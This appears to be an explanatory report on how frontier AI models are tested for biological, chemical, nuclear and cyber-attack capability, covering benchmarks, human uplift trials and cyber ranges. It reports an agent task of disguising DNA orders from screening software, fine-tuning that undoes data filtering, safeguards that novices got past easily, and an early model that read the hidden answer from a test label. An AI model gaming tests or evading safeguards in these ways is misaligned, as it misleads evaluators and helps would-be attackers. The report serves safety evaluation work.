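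Human experts can follow up a surprising answer and notice mistakes that no marking scheme anticipated. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. When they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also misread some papers and defended its false conclusions until the expert pointed out the error. These conversations reveal more about how a model reasons than a percentage score does, but other testers can't repeat them exactly, and different experts might reach a different judgement.

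### Agents that use biology software

An agent can search databases, write code and run specialised programs, so testers can grade the work it produces as well as the advice it gives. The AI Security Institute asked agents to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By late 2025 agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name them. They still struggled to complete a design, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

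*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, writing a program for a laboratory robot, and disguising a DNA order so that screening software would not flag it. The fragment and robot tasks are checked automatically. For example, the fragments must meet fixed criteria and reproduce the target exactly. Biologists with programming experience, given up to five hours per task, averaged 33% on fragment design, 20% on the robot task and 22% on the screening task.

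Every model outperformed the median human on all three tasks. Two models had perfect scores on the robot task, which relies on well-documented methods. Models did worst on the screening task, for which no published procedure exists. Several models refused to attempt it, so the screening result is weaker evidence about their ability.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the robot programs worked outside a simulation by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real machine. A human assistant described the set-up, supplied photographs and returned error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in the simulation, probably because of this feedback on errors. The experiment used a standard commercial kit. The three tasks together cover only part of any path to a weapon.

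A model's score also depends on whether it is based on the average attempt or the best of several. Reflection AI ran Beam three times on each of ten fragment-design problems. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82%), but solved every problem at least once. On the screening task, it averaged 27.9% across all attempts and 51.6% when only its best attempt at each problem was counted. Users will get results closer to the lower figure unless they can recognise a good result.

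In another SecureBio test, agents use biological design models through nine stages of a protein-design project. GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks but sometimes continued the work anyway. On the planning task, its responses always included a refusal but often also offered an alternative that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio observed that counting such a response as a refusal can hide part of what the model provided.

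OpenAI has begun testing whether models can predict the results of experiments, since an expert trying to make something new would need this ability. The tests use mostly unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The table gives the best score that OpenAI reported for Astra or for a new version trained not to refuse.

| What the model predicts | How OpenAI scores it | Best score | Warning level |
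|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | Agreement with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Share of the variation explained | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses that scientists had not previously characterised enter the cells of different mammals | Combined score, higher is better | 0.45 | 0.75 |
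| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together | Penalty for wrong predictions, lower is better | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the four warning levels, and OpenAI concluded that the model does not need the safeguards for Critical biological capability. This conclusion depends on the levels being set correctly. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also narrower than designing a new pathogen, so a low score suggests limited ability but does not rule out every route to one.

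One of the tests these replaced had a simpler flaw. Each problem contained five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, and the number that worked was meant to be hidden from the model. Some early versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test software that included the words "single true".

### Why chemical tests are fewer

OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in one risk category and uses biological tests to judge both. It gives priority to biology because the worst biological attack could be more severe than the worst chemical one. Anthropic also gives biology more attention. In one of its system cards from early 2026, the entries on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks start on the same page as the biology section, which runs for at least nine more pages.

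Using biology tests to judge a model's chemical skills saves effort, but it could miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry. Chemists and virologists use different materials and methods, and a question about growing a virus can't test whether a model understands a chemical reaction. Models also surpassed experts later in chemistry than in biology, which is another reason to test the two separately. The AI Security Institute has more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which experts score 48%. Other recent examples of chemical testing are Reflection AI's WMDP results and Scale AI's DualChem.

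All three mainly test knowledge. An agent test for chemistry comparable to ABC-Bench would show whether a model can put that knowledge to use.

### Nuclear and radiological tests

Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons are hard to grade because the correct answers may be classified. A company can write a question about weapon design, but its staff may not know whether the model's answer is right, and even marking it correct could reveal a secret. Testers therefore need government specialists cleared to see both the model's answers and the facts used to check them.

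The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began such tests with Anthropic in April 2024. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

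After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. The agency's findings informed this work, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, where it was right 96% of the time. Anthropic then began using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

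The 96% figure measures how well the classifier recognises worrying conversations, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. A few hundred prompts are also too few to establish that false alarms are very rare. Even if 300 harmless prompts had produced none, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier works well on real conversations, but this is the company's own early assessment.

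Through the partnership, government specialists can test a model in private and give the developer a tool or a list of warning signs without revealing the secret answers. But the developer and the public then have to trust a judgement they can't check. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it.

Many developers do little formal testing for nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI has no threshold for either, and Reflection AI's four categories of severe risk include neither. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks assessed under the company's scaling policy, but not nuclear or radiological ones. Radiological weapons receive the least attention, even though there are fewer physical barriers to making them than to making nuclear weapons.

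### Biological design models

Biological design models need different tests because they work with sequences instead of conversation. Some predict which changes would make a protein more stable, while others generate new proteins or whole genomes. These models keep improving, and many are public. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that RFdiffusion3, a recent open-source protein model, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

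Testers can hide part of a known sequence and measure how well the model predicts the missing part. They can also compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. In a third method, called probing, they train a small program on the model's internal activity to see whether that activity contains information about a trait such as virulence, the severity of disease that a microbe causes. None of these scores shows that a generated sequence would work in a living cell.

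Generated sequences are particularly hard to judge on a computer. *ViroBench* (2026) compared sequences from several versions of Evo, a family of genome models, with real viral genes. On short genes, the largest version of Evo 2 had a match score of 27.3 and a much smaller version had 26.9. But a poor match doesn't prove that a sequence is harmless, since quite different sequences can produce proteins that do the same job.

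In September 2025 King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo genome models to design complete bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A genome model can therefore help to design a whole virus, at least when the virus is small and well studied. Bacteriophages don't infect people, so the experiment doesn't show that the same approach would work for a human pathogen.

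Evo 2's developers tried to limit that risk by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of its training data. Users can't switch off this protection as they could a refusal, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further) on the missing data.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this with a version of Evo 2. Researchers measured how well it modelled viral sequences and predicted virulence and the effects of mutations, before and after fine-tuning. In some cases fine-tuning quickly restored abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent. By probing the model, the researchers also found that it held some relevant information before fine-tuning, perhaps because viruses share many biological patterns with other organisms.

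*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the same question for protein models. The researchers fine-tuned filtered models on viral data and measured how much extra computing they needed to match unfiltered models of the same size. They repeated the analysis without retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses made up 926 of the 1,461 human-infecting sequences in the test (63%), so an average over all of them could mostly reflect performance on that family.

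Excluding data therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on how easy the missing data is to obtain and how much skill and computing power the fine-tuning needs. Testing only the released model can't measure this, so testers of a model with public weights also need to fine-tune it in a secure setting and test it again.

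## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. Researchers run them because a model's own score can't show what a person would achieve with it. The person may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the answer or lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model. If that actor is a novice, they turn away applicants with laboratory training. They then randomly assign the recruits to two groups. Both groups may use the internet, but the control group may not use an AI model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Both groups get the same task, time and equipment. Graders mark the work without knowing who had a model, so their expectations can't affect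 the scores. Participants do know, however, and those without a model may try less hard.

Researchers can report the result as a difference or as a ratio. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio is three. If it raises the rate from 60% to 80%, the difference is 20 points, but the ratio is only 1.33. Neither figure alone shows how rare success was without the model or how rare it still is with it. The ratio is more useful for a chain of steps, because their success rates multiply. But it is unstable when few people succeed. If only one person in the control group succeeds, a second success there would cut the ratio in half.

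### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no experience of laboratory biology. The trial used a benign virus as a proxy to test whether models could help them learn the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

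The researchers assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The researchers blocked the internet group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

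The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during the 39 four-hour sessions. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began.

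Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from using models, but its data are compatible with effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

The model group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and, on average, about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

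Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect (a ratio of 1). This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it is weaker evidence in one respect, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results.

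The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step, except the final step of DNA assembly. Models seem to have helped people start and make progress, even though they didn't help more people finish. A real attacker might have more than eight weeks and so be able to finish, but the trial can't show how often that would happen.

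### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study also overestimated success, predicting rates of 12% and 27%.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If *p*₁ is the success rate without a model and *p*₂ the rate with one, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

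*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

A trial would need roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site tested only for an improvement, not for harm, so it would have needed about 250 per group. The researchers calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which at such low rates is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate.

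An easier task would have needed fewer people. The same formula gives about 40 per group if the success rate doubles from 30% to 60%. But a task can be too easy, because a model can't raise the success rate much if nearly everyone in the control group succeeds. Researchers therefore need a good estimate of the control group's success rate before they choose the size of the trial. Active Site's pilot tests did not reveal how hard novices would find the work.

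In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million. He considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. This one took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

### Bad advice and missing skill

The novices may have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice. These explanations lead to different forecasts for newer models, which could give better advice without making their users any better at handling cells.

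Hong and colleagues found evidence of both problems. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. The model group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them.

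*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring about current models, although better advice doesn't by itself show that more novices would succeed.

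Participants also may not have used the models well. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from extra use.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, where researchers could watch such problems directly. They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared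 with one of the five without it.

Ten people are too few to draw a conclusion from that gap. If the model had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper reports totals of four successes with the model and three without it after second attempts, but its description of the control group adds up to only two.

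Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on observing how people use a model instead of pursuing statistical power. During their preparations, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A developer could use this kind of detail to understand why a model helps or fails. But a developer whose threshold depends on how much a model helps still needs to estimate the size of that effect, and ten people are too few for that.

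### Scale AI's computer-based trial

Models helped novices far more in a trial that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Some had up to 13 hours for a task. Novices in the group with model access could use several models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

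Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly 3.5 times as high. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. An accuracy of 5% means one success for every 19 failures, and 17% means about one for every five. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

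On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised the novices' average from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts averaged 31%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices even when the novices had models.

Models made no clear difference on one long virology task. The control group averaged 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, but the researchers had given everyone the paper describing the central method, and finding that paper might otherwise have been the main way the model helped. Some model refusals and a missing section in the participants' instructions also make this result less reliable.

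The overall gain partly reflects whether novices recognise and copy a good answer, because models can answer many of these questions on their own. On several question sets, the models alone beat the novices who used them, and about 80% of the people with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. The gain is relevant to misuse, but it doesn't show that novices understood the answers or could use them in a laboratory.

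The assignment of participants was also less rigorous than in Active Site's trial. The ten people who did the written questions alternated between working with and without models, which let the researchers compare each person's results under both conditions, but the assignment was not random. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without models.

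Nearly 90% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This suggests the safeguards did little to stop a patient novice, at least on this mix of tasks. Many of the questions were dual-use, so a model might have answered them even if its safeguards were working as intended.

### Amazon's trial of attack plans

Other researchers have asked people to plan an attack on paper. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With only 15 teams, the study could have missed all but a very large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's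 2024 human study also measured written work and the search for information, as Hong and colleagues note, so neither study tested laboratory skill.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial that covered all four types of CBRN weapon. Most of the 527 participants had a little relevant education. The chemical part, for example, required at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but participants could not have a degree in it. Each participant received a scenario with an invented attacker, a target, a weapon and a limited budget, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

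The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. The control group wrote plans using only the internet. The model group had Amazon's model from the start. The crossover group wrote plans without the model on one day and revised them with the model on another.

This design gives two measures of uplift. The researchers measured help with writing a plan from scratch by comparing the model group's plans with all the plans people wrote without the model. They measured help with revision by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

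A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing whether the writers had used the model. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations read each plan. They rated the accuracy and completeness of its stages on 11-point scales and estimated the probability that it would succeed.

Amazon decided in advance what would count as "material uplift". At least one measure had to show a statistically significant improvement after correcting for the number of measures tested. The improvement also had to be at least 10% of the scale (one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on a probability scale). The same measure had to meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The table gives the results. Its probabilities are the lowest of the experts' average estimates for plans written or revised with the model.

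| Type of weapon | Share of model instruction rated expert-level | Probability of delivering the weapon | Probability of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The model often gave expert-level instruction about chemical weapons, but the plans didn't improve enough to meet the rule. A good explanation does little to improve a plan if people can already find an equally good one online, or if the plan is weak in a part the explanation doesn't cover.

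The radiological result is harder to check. The results table marks it as material uplift, which under Amazon's rule means that at least one measure improved enough in both comparisons. But the main text describes a significant radiological gain only for plans written from scratch, and it doesn't name the measure that passed both comparisons or give the size of the improvement in revised plans. The text therefore provides better evidence that the model helped people create radiological plans than that it helped them improve existing ones.

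Another weakness of the revision comparison is that the control group didn't come back for a second day, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Some of the improvement in the crossover group's plans could have come from extra time and a second look. A better design would let one group revise its plans with only the internet.

Amazon's 10% requirement can also miss large relative gains when success is rare. If a model raised the estimated probability of mass casualties from 1% to 3%, the probability would triple, but the increase of two percentage points would still be eight short of the requirement. This problem matters most for biological plans, which had the lowest estimated probabilities. Amazon could reduce it by also setting a limit on the ratio of the probabilities with and without the model, although estimates of that ratio would be imprecise at such low rates.

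After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content moderation. Amazon then retested the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a rare public example of a developer fixing and retesting a model because it exceeded a numerical threshold. But the retest measured the model with its safeguards in place, so it doesn't establish that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

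Amazon had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own model. The experts' blind grading and the rule set in advance limited its ability to choose a favourable result. The grades are still opinions about plans, and researchers could not ethically check them by carrying out an attack.

### Why the results differ

Scale AI's trial found a large effect and Active Site's found an unclear one, but the trials measured different things. Scale AI counted correct answers on a computer, while Active Site required people to produce cells, DNA and a virus. Differences between models can't explain the gap, because the two trials used many of the same models from mid-2025. In Active Site's trial, the group with model access also did better on most of the early steps. The results are compatible if models help novices find information but help them much less with finishing a long physical task.

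Results also vary by task within a single trial. Amazon found material uplift for only one type of weapon, and Scale AI's participants gained nothing on the task for which everyone received the key paper. An overall average would hide these differences. If the control group was poorly informed, a developer also can't use the trial to predict how much a model would help someone who has already found the main sources.

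The age of the models matters more when comparing RAND's trial with later ones. RAND tested models from 2023, so its finding provides little evidence about models from 2026. Amazon doesn't name the unreleased model it tested, so outsiders can't date its result precisely.

A user's skill may increase or reduce how much a model helps them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, while a novice may follow the bad answer for days. But a novice has more to learn, and an expert may already know what the model offers. Active Site found no clear difference in benefit between participants with more and less biology experience, but all of them were close to novices, so the result can't settle how much a model would help a trained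 team.

### Trials with newer models

Anthropic has compared experts using its 2026 model Mythos with experts who had only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that people with doctoral-level expertise worked much faster with Anthropic's models and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments. All the protocols still contained critical errors that would have made the experiments fail. The study gives some evidence that the models help experts, but it assessed written protocols, not laboratory work.

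The public evidence on how much models help novices in a laboratory still comes from 2025 models. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its newer Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Hindustan Times. Active Site planned a second trial for later in 2026. A mentor from Active Site expects it to provide chat logs, laboratory notes and surveys, according to *Active Site*, a call for research fellows published by MATS.

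A larger effect in that trial wouldn't mean an equal rise in the risk of an attack, because laboratory skill is only one of the barriers. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of Active Site's trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this estimate is based on judgement rather than measurement.

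Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using cheaper tests on each model released in between. Four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its first trial, so a separate trial for every release would be impractical. He accepts that his proposal suits only releases a developer can reverse, which excludes models whose weights are published.

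## Testing offensive cyber capability

Testers can measure hacking skill more directly than the skills needed to make biological weapons. Active Site's novices worked with a benign virus because nobody could safely give them a dangerous one, but testers can have a model carry out a real attack on a copy of a network that is sealed off from the outside world. To prove that it got in, the model has to return a hidden piece of text or a password, which a program can check immediately. The testers can then reset the network and repeat the attack as often as their budget allows.

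A copy of a real network used for testing has the same software but usually lacks the security staff who might notice an intruder and respond. Most of these tests also have the model work alone, so they don't measure how much it would help a human attacker (uplift).

### Puzzles and software flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has puzzles at four levels, from non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

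Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. The table shows how harder tests cover some of what the puzzles leave out.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden text | Most of the other steps in an attack |
| Known flaw | Build a working attack from a flaw that the testers supply | Finding the flaw |
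| Unknown flaw | Find a flaw in software and, in some tests, exploit it | Getting into a network and moving through it |
| Cyber range | Carry out an attack of many steps in a simulated network | Usually live defenders, the noise of real users and any penalty for setting off alarms |

ExploitBench is a test of the second kind. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it to compare Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, with other models. According to AISI's summary of the joint assessment, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to a second-hand report by Mathrubhumi. If that figure is right, the test can no longer measure progress. A model tested on known flaws may also remember published accounts of them from its training.

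Testers can avoid the memory problem by planting new flaws in software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, did this for a contest that ended in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the finalists' AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 of them. A year earlier, the semi-finalists had found 37%. The contest was about defence, but attackers could also use the ability to find flaws.

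Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they could count the ones that every team missed. In real software, testers can count the flaws a model finds but not the ones it misses, because nobody knows how many remain. Human experts may also have to confirm that a flaw is new, which makes tests on real software slower to score.

Tests on real software, however, are closer to the threat. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested models on real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Seven is too few to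 rule out some ability at that level, since a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about 21% of the time.

OpenAI's own experts got further when they tested Astra. Socket reports that the model found several unknown flaws in an operating system and built a working attack on its hardened core within 12 hours. OpenAI disclosed the findings so that the flaws could be repaired. It has not named the products, so outsiders can't yet check how well protected the system was.

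### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

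AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

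Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on a long attack. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of passing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is then:

*P* = *p*³²

A model that passes each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts, and one that passes each step 98.4% of the time would finish about 60%. Some steps are much harder than others, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model can go from rarely finishing a range to finishing it most of the time without a large change in any one skill.

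Ten attempts with each version of Mythos are also too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would have at least six of those successes 18% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it was stronger.

The results also depend on the computing budget. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. The ranges were easier than many real targets because the model started with access to the network, no one defended the network, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself but couldn't say whether it would succeed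 against a well-defended one.

### Cyber time horizons

A cyber time horizon is meant to give testers a single scale for comparing several years of models, which neither puzzles nor ranges provide. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, the institute assigns a human completion time to each of its shorter, self-contained tasks and works out how a model's success rate changes as the tasks get longer. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

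In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate that multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

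The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. When Mythos and GPT-5.5 are excluded, leaving out any other single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The human completion times are less certain, because experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

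Mythos Preview completed all six of those long tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute removed the limit. Nobody can tell from these results where the models would begin to fail, so the upper end of their time horizons is mostly guesswork. Removing the limit for every task makes success rates too high to calculate a horizon.

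A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. It found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested could complete three-hour tasks half the time. Its doubling times aren't directly comparable with the British one, but both studies found that progress had sped up.

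### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy because its tasks had become too easy. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contained flaws planted for an attacker to find, Zero Energy had no planted route. Until a model solved it, a failure could have meant either that the model was weak or that there was no way in.

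The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But in December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it in every completed run. The table combines the success counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

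| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still fail in later ones, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. The institute gave the models a goal and no hints, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

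The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve its performance. But a mistake in the set-up made the starting position easier than the institute had intended, by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do from inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The institute plans to test both starting points in the next version.

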